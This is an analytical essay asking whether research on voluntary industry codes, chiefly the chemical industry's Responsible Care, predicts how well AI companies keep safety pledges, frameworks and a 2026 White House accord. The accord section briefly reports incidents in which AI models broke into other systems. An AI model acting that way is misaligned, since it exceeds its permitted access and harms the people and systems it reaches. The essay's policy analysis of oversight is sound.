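# Do Findings on Earlier Voluntary Industry Codes Apply to AI Safety Pledges?

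## What happened to earlier voluntary codes after companies signed them?

A voluntary code is a set of rules, usually written by a trade association or a government, that companies agree to follow although no law requires them to. Such codes became common in environmental policy from the late 1980s. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) reports more than 300 agreements between companies and regulators in the European Union and around 200 in the United States. Regulators like these codes because they need no new legislation, and companies often like them because they may prevent it. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now make voluntary promises about safety, and the record of the older codes is a natural starting point for predicting how well AI companies will keep those promises.

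The record of adherence to earlier voluntary codes is discouraging, though people often describe it too loosely. Adherence means doing what a promise said when the company made it. A report of poor adherence may mean that signers did no better than companies that never signed, that late signers did less than early ones, or that the same signers did less as the years passed. The last two are compliance decay, which is a fall in adherence over time or from a code's first signers to its later ones. A code that made no difference from the start failed in another way, since there was no initial improvement to lose. The distinction matters for predicting conduct, because a promise kept this year is weak evidence about next year if signers slacken, but this year's conduct is a fair guide if codes simply attract companies that change nothing.

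The usual explanation for poor adherence is free riding, which means benefiting from the good name a code gives an industry without following the code. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) treats an industry's reputation as a commons, like a fishery. Outsiders can rarely tell a clean plant from a dirty one, so all companies gain when the industry's reputation improves and suffer when one of them has an accident. A company can free ride by staying out of the code, or by signing it and doing nothing. Signing is especially attractive to poor performers, because membership looks like evidence of diligence if an accident ends in court. Economists call it adverse selection when poor performers join for that protection, and moral hazard when members who already have it spend less on prevention.

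All this makes codes hard to study. Signers may have differed from non-signers before the code existed, and a careless reader can mistake this difference, called a selection effect, for the code's effect. If dirtier companies are more likely to sign, signers can look worse than non-signers even where the code helps. A code that does nothing can also look good because cleaner companies signed it.

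### Responsible Care

Responsible Care, which the US Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council) adopted in 1989, is the most closely studied voluntary code. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite industry figures showing that favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, while unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. People who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The large producers concluded that they could do little about the industry's reputation on their own.

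Every member of the association had to adopt the code or leave. The code had ten guiding principles and more than 100 management practices, grouped into six sets and covering subjects from emergency planning to the transport of chemicals. The practices required companies to have certain procedures and specialists but set no level of performance. For instance, the pollution rules called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but left the amount to each company. King and Lenox point out that a firm could have met them with a programme to use less office paper.

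Enforcement was even more lenient. Members assessed their own progress once a year, and each company's chief executive signed the form, but no outsider checked it. According to Nash (2002), in *Industry Codes of Practice*, members at first had no deadline for putting the practices in place, and only a consultant who tabulated the results knew how any individual member was doing. The association's policy allowed it to expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it never did. This was partly excusable because antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors may jointly impose on one another. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In 1996 the association tightened the rules, telling members to have every practice in place by the end of 1999 and starting to give a board committee the names of those lagging behind. Some companies reportedly resigned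 under the pressure.

### Did members cut pollution faster?

To test whether the code had any effect, King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which US factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of those firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 by 1996, but they were large and owned roughly a third of the facilities.

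Adding up pounds of chemicals would have misled them, because the register includes both phosgene, a war gas, and food colouring. King and Lenox therefore weighted each chemical by its toxicity. US law sets a quantity above which a company must report an accidental spill, from one pound for the most dangerous substances to 5,000 pounds for mild ones, and the weight was one divided by that quantity. A pound of arsenic thus counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit in that year:

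relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − emissions predicted from size and branch

A positive score means a facility is dirtier than its peers. A company improves when its average score falls from one year to the next.

The companies that joined were larger than average, more concentrated on chemicals and better known (King and Lenox measured this by asking business students which names they recognised). They were also dirtier, because they worked in dirtier branches of the industry and emitted more than comparable companies within each branch. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was modest, about a tenth of a standard deviation a year, but statistically significant.

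The difference between members and non-members was no longer significant when King and Lenox added fixed effects, which in practice compare each company with itself at other times. This analysis relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it has little power to detect an effect. King and Lenox were therefore fairly confident that membership had not sped up improvement, but much less confident that it had slowed it down.

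After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their weighted emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by only about two. This gap remained in models with fixed effects. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped most outside its membership, by drawing the attention of campaigners and regulators to companies that had not joined. Total weighted emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the period. If the code caused part of that fall, a comparison of members with non-members will miss it, and the data can't be used to determine how large that part was.

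Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed the selection problem using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They used instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but do not directly affect how much a particular plant pollutes. Because a company joins with all its plants, conditions at its other plants can supply such a variable. In their example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make Dow more willing to join, but it gives nobody a direct reason to cut emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant still does worse than similar plants whose owners did not join, its own earlier problems are an unlikely explanation. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also used a company's membership of the trade association before Responsible Care existed, and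 the share of participants in its branch of the industry.

The study estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% and its pollution relative to the scale of its operations by 15.1%. Plants in the sample cut pollution by about 4% a year on average, so the estimated increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of reductions.

The size of that effect is less certain than the precise figures suggest. An earlier working paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered 2,735 plants of 1,523 firms and gave a main estimate of only about 5% higher pollution intensity, with a plausible range from 2% lower to 12% higher. Several specifications that estimated the effect separately for different periods gave increases of 7–9%, but these passed only the loosest conventional test of significance. The working paper is most useful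 for showing that most of the raw difference between members and non-members came from the kind of company that joined. Members' plants looked roughly 20% more pollution-intensive than others before any correction for this selection, and 3% to 5% more after it.

The method also assumes that a cleaner process at one plant does not make it cheaper to clean up its sister plants, which no test can fully confirm. And only one of the six sets of practices covered pollution. Members may have put more effort into process safety, the area most relevant to the Bhopal disaster, and separate evidence suggests that Responsible Care reduced accidents. Still, the two research teams used different methods, and neither found that members cut pollution faster.

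### What outside certification added

King and Lenox blamed the weak results on the lack of sanctions and of informed outsiders to apply them. The association later came close to testing the point about outsiders when it required independent auditors to certify every member. It announced the requirement in 2002, started the scheme in 2005, and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete their audits.

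*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in emissions at members' plants after certification became mandatory with the change at other chemical plants over the same years, again using instrumental variables to deal with selection. It detected no effect of certification on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) made the same kind of comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect.

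Outside checks may still be useful. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explained in an early draft of the emissions paper that the auditors certified that a company had a management system with goals and procedures, but did not hold it to any level of emissions. Also, by 2002, laws and regulations covered 75% of the activities that the original code had asked for, up from 13% in 1988, so non-members had to do much of the same work anyway.

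### Early and late signers

The best evidence that late signers do less comes from the US electricity industry. In 1993 President Clinton committed the United States to returning greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, and his administration was looking into tradable emission permits. Burning fossil fuels for electricity produced about 40% of the country's carbon dioxide. The utilities' trade associations responded with Climate Challenge, an agreement with the Department of Energy that they hoped would make regulation unnecessary. Each company chose its own commitment for 2000 and reported on it annually. The department reviewed the reports but penalised nobody, and companies could leave at any time.

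Delmas and Montes-Sancho followed 132 large investor-owned utilities, of which 62 signed a voluntary code at an official ceremony in March 1995, after helping to negotiate its rules. Another 21 signed between the end of 1995 and the end of 1998, and 49 never did. From 1996 to 2000, the early joiners reduced their carbon dioxide per unit of electricity significantly more than the non-participants. The late joiners did not, and participants as a whole did not differ significantly from non-participants. Delmas and Montes-Sancho put the relative reduction at 14.1% for early joiners and 1.6% for all participants. The size of the early joiners' reduction is less certain than its direction, because the same passage also lists a typical early joiner's emissions as falling from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour, which would be a fall of about 70%.

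Early and late joiners had signed for different reasons. Early joiners tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental measures, and they had more dealings with regulators. They were also more often among the biggest sellers in their state and had already spent more on pollution control. Late joiners had spent less on it than even the companies that never signed.

Utilities that joined late were under pressure to sign. Nine months after the ceremony, a non-profit group listed Virginia Power among the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. In October 1996 the Department of Energy announced that participants had already pledged cuts equal to almost half of what the United States had promised internationally. A utility that signed after that could avoid being listed and reasonably expect nobody to notice if it contributed little.

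So later signers adhered less than the first ones, though no company necessarily became less diligent. It is harder to tell whether signing led even the early joiners to reduce emissions. Delmas and Montes-Sancho corrected for selection by predicting who would join, from factors such as state politics and company size, and then relating predicted membership to emissions. This isolates the programme's effect only if state politics influenced emissions solely through joining, but a utility in a state that favoured environmental protection surely had other reasons to reduce them.

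The pattern is also not universal. King and Lenox looked for it in Responsible Care and found that the founding members were already dirtier than their peers, and that the companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 resembled them in this and most other respects.

There is less evidence that the same signers slackened over time than the reputation of voluntary codes suggests. The working paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger gives the gap in pollution intensity between members and comparable non-members in three-year blocks: 9% in 1990–92, 5% in 1993–95, 2% in 1996–98 and 9% in 1999–2001. Those differences are within the margin of error and show no trend, and they describe the membership as a whole, which changed somewhat over the years. King and Lenox found that members improved after 1990 at about the same rate as before. Delmas and Montes-Sancho review an early evaluation of Climate Challenge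 that found no advantage for participants in the programme's first years, so there was no initial success that could have faded.

### Evidence in favour of codes

Some codes may have done better. In the 33/50 programme, the US Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to cut their releases of certain toxic chemicals by 1995. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions*, describe conflicting findings on its effect. A 1999 study credited the programme with significant reductions, but a 2007 study found that the effect disappeared after accounting for changes over time unrelated to participation.

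The case for ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard with outside auditors, is stronger. Vidovic and colleagues describe studies by Potoski and Prakash and by Toffel as the most systematic work on it. Both found that certified facilities reduced emissions more than uncertified ones. A third study, by Russo, found that emissions fell further the longer a facility had been certified.

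These results seem to conflict with the failure of Responsible Care's certification, which the chemical association had modelled on ISO 14001. One possible reason is that facilities generally choose to seek an ISO certificate, while Responsible Care required every member to be certified. If so, part of the ISO effect may be a selection effect that the statistical corrections did not fully remove.

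The emissions studies measured environmental harm, but Responsible Care asked for management practices, which a company could carry out in full without reducing its emissions. The poor results could therefore reflect low adherence, undemanding promises or both. Interviews get closer to what companies did. Nash describes a study of 16 mid-sized members in which some managers said the code had merely led them to document existing habits, while others called it a whole new way of thinking. Yet all 16 companies had set up audits of the carriers that moved their chemicals, and several had dropped distributors that fell short, changes that wouldn't show up in a factory's emissions.

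The distributors' code became tougher than the manufacturers'. Distributors were tired of separate inspections by each supplier, so the National Association of Chemical Distributors made independent on-site audits compulsory in 1998 and expelled nine companies that refused them. It had expelled three others in 1995 for refusing an earlier review of their written policies. A distributor that lost its standing risked losing suppliers, and the manufacturers' association had never been able to threaten its own members with that penalty. When Nash wrote in 2002, it was still unknown whether the stricter code had led to fewer spills.

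## What have AI companies promised, and how much have they kept?

AI companies make public promises about safety, or safety pledges, both jointly and individually. The joint pledges are the most similar to Responsible Care and Climate Challenge. The three large ones are a set of commitments to the White House in 2023, another at a government summit in Seoul in 2024, and an accord with President Trump in September 2026. The most important individual pledges are safety frameworks, in which a company says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

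### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight commitments. Eight more companies signed that September, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, partly by letting outsiders attack them, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect their model weights (the files that hold a trained model) and to reward people who reported flaws. The remaining commitments were to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models could do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

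The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Nobody was assigned to check whether they did, and there was no penalty for failing.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the first comprehensive check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The commitment on societal risks, for instance, became four questions: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, takes steps on privacy and takes steps to protect children. For each of the 16 companies, the researchers used only what the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, not press reports or leaks. A company met an indicator if these documents gave enough evidence that it had done what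 the text described. Its score was the share of the 30 indicators it met.

Two of Wang and colleagues' team independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments. If two people using the same rubric differ on almost a quarter of cases, a company could honestly believe it had kept a promise that others thought it had broken.

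OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The average was about 53%, though Wang and colleagues give 52% in one version of their abstract and 54% in another. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway. None met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had arrangements for sharing information with the US government, or that their tests covered every risk the commitments listed.

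The worst results concerned model weights. Anyone who steals these files can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so protecting them matters a great deal. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9%, but that is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and nobody scored above two-thirds.)

### Disclosure and conduct

Wang and colleagues scored what companies disclosed, not what they did, so a low score does not show that a company broke its promise. A zero means that they found no adequate public document. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven and still scored badly. The protection of model weights is the clearest example, since describing defences in detail may help attackers get past them. The low average also includes companies that mostly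 don't develop models and had few weights to protect.

Other scores are probably too generous. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, but companies that made no audio or image models received full marks. Among the eight that did make them, the average was 84%. Companies also received credit for a constructive step even when they were doing something else that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues observe that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

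The scores are most informative about public reporting, because publishing is what the companies promised to do there. Even OpenAI missed two of the seven reporting indicators, which covered its models' limitations and suitable uses. These misses come closer to real failures to keep a promise than a zero for undisclosed security measures does.

A journalist's earlier survey partly supports this picture. On the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signers what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found more progress on testing, watermarking and safety research than on information sharing, reporting of flaws by outsiders, and public reporting. Both assessments relied on what companies chose to disclose.

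### The gap between early and late signers

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. This resembles the gap between early and late joiners in Climate Challenge, although the late utilities joined between nine months and almost four years after the founders, and the second group of AI companies signed only two months after the first. Wang and colleagues consider whether the first group scored higher because it had more time to publish documents, but both groups had over 15 months. They think it more likely that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better.

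Their data support this explanation. Six of the seven original signers belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, and those six had the highest scores, averaging 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the companies that signed in September. The date of signing therefore explains little beyond what Forum membership already explains. This conclusion depends on Inflection alone, an unusual case because most of its staff had left for Microsoft in March 2024. Without it, the early signers and the Forum's members are the same six companies, and these scores could not be used to separate the effect of signing early from the effect of being a leading developer.

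Forum membership also earned points directly, since it was how most companies met the indicator on exchanging information about risks, but that accounts for only about three percentage points of a much larger gap. A better explanation is that the commitments suited the leading developers. The July text applied to models more powerful than any then available and named GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples, all products of the first signers. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best. A business that mainly used other companies' models had less to test, protect or report. The gap between early and late signers is therefore probably a selection effect, and it is weak evidence that late signers were free riding.

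### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable. The signers also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. The promise to publish a framework is easier to check than most of the 2023 commitments, because it set a date and required a public document.

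A safety framework starts from a particular kind of harm, such as a model helping someone who has basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The company then sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. To find out whether a model has reached the threshold, the company might give it laboratory problems to solve, or compare how well novices plan a task with and without its help. Testers try to draw out the model's best performance, because a weak test could make a dangerous model look safe.

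If the model is clearly below the threshold, the company can release it with ordinary precautions. If the model has reached the threshold, the company must add the safeguards that the framework prescribes, and should wait if they are not ready. The safeguards usually include measures against misuse, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and against theft of the weights.

The test results may be ambiguous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had not established whether the model had crossed the threshold for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but could no longer rule it out. It applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, including filters for a narrow range of questions about such weapons and limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights.

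The research organisation METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025, all of them among the 20 that had signed the Seoul commitments. More may have published since. More than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Z.ai, which had signed as Zhipu AI, still had not published a framework. The institute also urged Mistral, another signer, to publish a full framework. Most signers kept the simplest part of the promise, though some did so late, and new laws on safety frameworks have since given companies another reason to publish.

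After a company publishes a framework, each step from testing a model to applying safeguards can still fail. The Future of Life Institute found that some frameworks describe thresholds in words rather than numbers, which leaves the company to judge whether its model has crossed one. It found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. OpenAI's leadership can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, and it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the agreement of top executives. Responsible Care's pollution rules were similarly vague. An AI company has even more freedom than a chemical company had under that code, because it writes its own framework and can change it, as several companies have done with their promises to pause.

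### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI and organised an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The summer 2026 edition of its index covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral, and the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The index uses 37 indicators in six domains. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey sent to the companies.

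Seven experts on AI and its governance then graded each company from A to F in each domain. They worked from written standards but decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the experts disagreed.

Anthropic received the highest overall grade and led in five of the six domains, while OpenAI led in risk assessment. Google DeepMind was also near the top. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed overall. Companies scored lowest on existential safety, which covers their preparations for AI that could threaten human survival. No company received higher than a C− in that domain, and most received a D or worse.

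Some of the experts are campaigners. Sneha Revanur, for example, founded the advocacy group Encode, and David Krueger founded the organisation Evitable. Their involvement does not make the grades wrong, but a different panel might have been more lenient about existential safety, where experts disagree on how large the danger is and what would reduce it.

More fundamentally, the grades measure how good a company's precautions are, not whether it kept its word. A company that promised very little and did all of it would still fail, and one with an ambitious framework could get a good grade while breaking parts of it. The index does contain some evidence about promises, including the judgment that reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. But readers cannot use the grades to work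 out what share of their promises companies kept.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which were among the first to sign the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord. xAI had not signed in 2023.

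The accord sets out four layers of control and audit. First, each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, and should make sure they do not break into other systems. This last point followed several incidents in which models had done so. Second, an internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should receive all their reports and see that the company acts on them.

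The accord imposes no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". The text acknowledges that turning the steps into law may eventually make sense. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

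NPR also points out that some of the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. This will make the accord's effect hard to measure. If an auditor finds good controls at a signatory in 2027, the company may have had them before it signed.

The accord had no deadlines in September, but on 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The promise about the board is weaker. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have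 the committee meet by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Still, the companies agreed on these dates about nine weeks after the signing, whereas the chemical association took seven years to give its members a deadline.

The task force also acts as a kind of supervisor for the accord. In October it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that failure to take responsibility would "not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Its supervision will add little if it never penalises anyone, as the Department of Energy never did under Climate Challenge.

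Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or ask an auditor to examine only a few risks, and still claim to have kept its promise. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and might gain from stricter rules about who can do them.

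Responsible Care's outside audits, which had no detectable effect, nevertheless support the objection. The accord's auditors, like the chemical industry's, will examine controls that each company has designed for itself. Unless the auditors also judge whether those controls are strict enough, a company could pass its audit just by following its own undemanding rules.

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published an independent assessment of whether companies are keeping to the accord. Commentators have mostly discussed its wording and its reliance on self-policing. After 31 December, outsiders should at least be able to ask each company whether it has formed a team and hired an auditor, but it will take longer to learn whether either has changed how the company trains and releases its models.

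### What the AI record lacks

Nobody has compared signers of the AI pledges with similar companies that did not sign, as researchers did for the older codes. Such a comparison would be difficult because there are few frontier AI companies (those that develop the most capable general-purpose models) and most of the American ones have signed a pledge. Wang and colleagues scored only signers, so their average of 53% might be an improvement on what the companies would otherwise have done, or no change.

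There is also no good measure of what the companies did before they signed. In part of their search, Wang and colleagues looked for relevant actions "since the beginning of 2023", about six months before the first companies signed, so some of the practices that earned points could be older than the promise. AI has no counterpart to the Toxics Release Inventory, which covered the same factories before and after Responsible Care began. The AI scores cover a single moment and rely on documents that companies chose to publish, so they cannot show whether the same signers complied less over time.

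The Future of Life Institute's index covers both signers and non-signers of the earlier pledges, but its rankings can't be used to determine whether signing made any company safer, because they mostly reflect which companies each government approached. The four companies in the index that signed the 2023 White House commitments ranked above all five that did not. Signers of the Seoul commitments did not consistently rank higher. Two of the three companies that failed, xAI and Mistral, had signed them, and Alibaba Cloud, which had not, ranked above both. The most likely reason for the difference is that the White House recruited mainly large American companies, which had more money and staff for safety work, while the Seoul signers were more varied.

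## When can findings from one industry be applied to another?

Knowing exactly how Responsible Care affected its members' pollution would not be enough to predict what a similar code would do in AI. That effect is an average across particular companies under particular laws, and a code may improve some companies' conduct without changing that of others. The average can change with a different mix of companies or different laws, even if the same causes are at work.

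The causes of a code's effects are more useful for prediction than the effects themselves. If chemical companies neglected the pollution rules because nobody penalised them, for instance, we can ask whether anybody would penalise an AI company. But researchers observe effects and usually have to infer the causes. The chemical industry's Responsible Care code offers an unusual chance to infer them, because researchers have measured two of its results over almost the same years. Members did not cut pollution faster than other companies, but they seem to have had fewer accidents.

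### The effect on accidents

The evidence on accidents comes from *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, who followed 2,963 chemical plants owned by 1,867 firms from 1988 to 2001. They counted 304 accidents that killed at least one worker or put at least three in hospital, in almost 24,000 plant-years (one plant-year is one plant observed for one year). Employers had to report these accidents to the federal workplace safety agency.

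Members' plants had accidents in 1.59% of plant-years, compared with 1.12% at other plants, but members may have owned more dangerous plants to begin with. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran therefore again used an instrumental variable, this time the share of hazardous air pollutants in a company's toxic releases. The law already required companies to control these pollutants strictly, so a company that released a lot of them could sign a code about pollution and get the publicity at little extra cost. The equipment used to control these pollutants burns or absorbs gases before they leave the plant and does not prevent accidents such as a worker falling or a vessel bursting.

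After this correction, membership appeared to reduce accidents at members' plants by 69%, from 4.31 to 1.32 per 100 plants a year. The estimated reduction was 86% for a narrower group of accidents, which consisted of leaks, fires, explosions and similar events, plus accidents in which inspectors found violations of safety rules that overlapped with the code. The effect on fatal accidents alone was not statistically significant.

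The direction of these results is more believable than their size. The two significant reductions met only the loosest conventional threshold for statistical significance. The estimates also imply that, without the code, there would have been 6.70 accidents of the narrower kind per 100 plants but only 4.31 of all kinds, which is impossible. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the code, they estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the main estimate.

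The study's estimate also depends on which plants are included. With the main method, the estimated reduction was 2.99 accidents per 100 plants for members' plants, but only 1.76 for all plants in the sample. If the estimate varies this much within one industry, there is little reason to expect it to hold for AI companies.

### Does self-interest explain the difference?

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that members prevented accidents because it was in their financial interest. An accident can bring lawsuits, higher insurance premiums and a wrecked plant, and they estimate the property damage alone at about $26 million. Managers can also prevent many accidents fairly cheaply by being attentive and reorganising work. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment or a redesigned process, and a company gains little from it when the law does not restrict the chemical and the pollution harms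 the neighbours rather than the company.

This is plausible, but self-interest alone doesn't explain why members would be more careful than non-members, because a company that gains from preventing accidents has the same reason to do so whether or not it signs a code. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran answer that managers overlook safety until something draws their attention to it. Responsible Care may have drawn their attention through the annual report that chief executives had to sign and through regional meetings, where the heads of leading firms pressured those who lagged behind.

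Research on government inspections lends this some support. *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance* (Gray and Scholz, 1989) studied 6,842 manufacturing plants and estimated that 10% more inspections with penalties would reduce accidents by 2%. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) describe one explanation, which is that managers are surprised when an inspector finds serious problems and then look harder for hazards of every kind, including some that no rule covers. A voluntary code might have the same effect on managers who have overlooked a danger to their own company, but it would have much less effect on managers who know that other people will bear the harm.

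Later data are less encouraging. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) applied a similar model to 1,460 plants from 1995 to 2010 in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, an early version of their study of outside certification. They found no significant effect of membership on accidents, and suggest that the code helped only in its early years or that the rest of the industry caught up. Their sample contained only 150 accidents, so they could have missed a modest effect. But their results also raise doubts about the earlier study by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in which the share of hazardous air pollutants strongly predicted membership. Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant relationship between the two. They had expected the opposite relationship to the one in the earlier study, reasoning that companies already paying for pollution controls would not want the added expense of a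 code.

The same paper shows how easily an explanation can be fitted to results that later change. Li and colleagues proposed that outside certification helps where a code is failing, as with pollution, and adds nothing where companies already have good reasons to comply, as with accidents. They relied on an early draft of the emissions study by Vidovic and colleagues, which found a reduction after certification. The final version found no such reduction, which removed one of the two results their explanation was meant to account for.

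Self-interest is still the most plausible reason why Responsible Care did better on accidents than on pollution, but the strength of that motive depends on how much of an accident's cost the company bears. Germany made industrial firms insure their workers against accidents in 1884. Guinnane and Streb's *Incentives that saved lives* found that the scheme compensated injured workers successfully but did less to limit the growth in accidents. Insurance spreads the cost of accidents across companies, so it rewards caution only if careless companies pay more. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that accidents at one chemical company harmed others, so competitors may also bear some of the cost.

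The company bears only a very small share of the losses from the largest disasters. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, discusses "judgment-proof" companies, which own too little to pay for all the harm they might cause. Such a company has no financial reason to worry about damage beyond the amount that would bankrupt it. The accidents in the chemical study mostly fell well short of that amount, but the damage from many of the dangers in AI safety frameworks, such as an attack with a biological weapon, could far exceed it. The finding that members had fewer accidents is therefore a better guide to AI failures that would cost the developer a lot of money than to catastrophes that would mainly harm other people.

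### A simple model of keeping, breaching and revising

A simple model can show how such causes might combine. Suppose that an AI company has promised to delay any model that fails a certain safety test, and that its newest model has just failed. The company can keep its promise, release the model in breach of it, or openly revise the promise so that it no longer requires a delay. The model assumes that the company chooses whichever costs least:

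cost of keeping the promise = c − b

cost of breach = p × L

cost of revision = r

Here c is the cost of the delay, and b is what the company gains from it, such as a better reputation or a lower risk of an accident. p is the chance that someone discovers a breach, and L is the company's loss if that happens. r is the harm to the company from revising the promise, which might include bad publicity and angry staff.

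Suppose, using invented numbers, that c is 400, b is 100, L is 500 and r is 200. Keeping the promise then costs 300 and revising it costs 200. If the chance of discovery is 0.3, breaching it costs only 150 on average, so the company breaches.

Now suppose that a new auditor raises the chance of discovery to 0.8, which raises the expected cost of a breach to 400. If the company cannot revise its promise, it keeps it, at a cost of 300. If it can revise the promise, it does so, because that costs only 200. Better detection then prevents the breach but not the release of the model, and an outsider who counted only breaches would record an improvement.

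With these numbers, even certain detection would not make the company keep its promise if it could revise it, because revising always costs 100 less. The company would keep its promise only if revising cost more, keeping the promise brought a larger benefit, or the delay cost less, and if the chance of discovery were also high enough. If b were greater than c, the company would gain from the delay and might choose it without a promise. High adherence is therefore weak evidence that a promise changed what a company did.

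The differences between AI and the older industries could affect every term:

| Difference | Terms it might change |
|---|---|
| There are few companies, and they are famous | b, because each has a larger share of the industry's reputation; p, because outsiders have fewer companies to watch |
| The public pays attention | p and L for breaches; r for revisions |
| Companies can rewrite their promises | r |
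| The feared disaster has not happened | b, because the value of precautions is hard to see; p, because no visible harm reveals a breach |
| The technology changes quickly | c, because a delay may mean falling behind; r, because a company may be able to call an old promise outdated |
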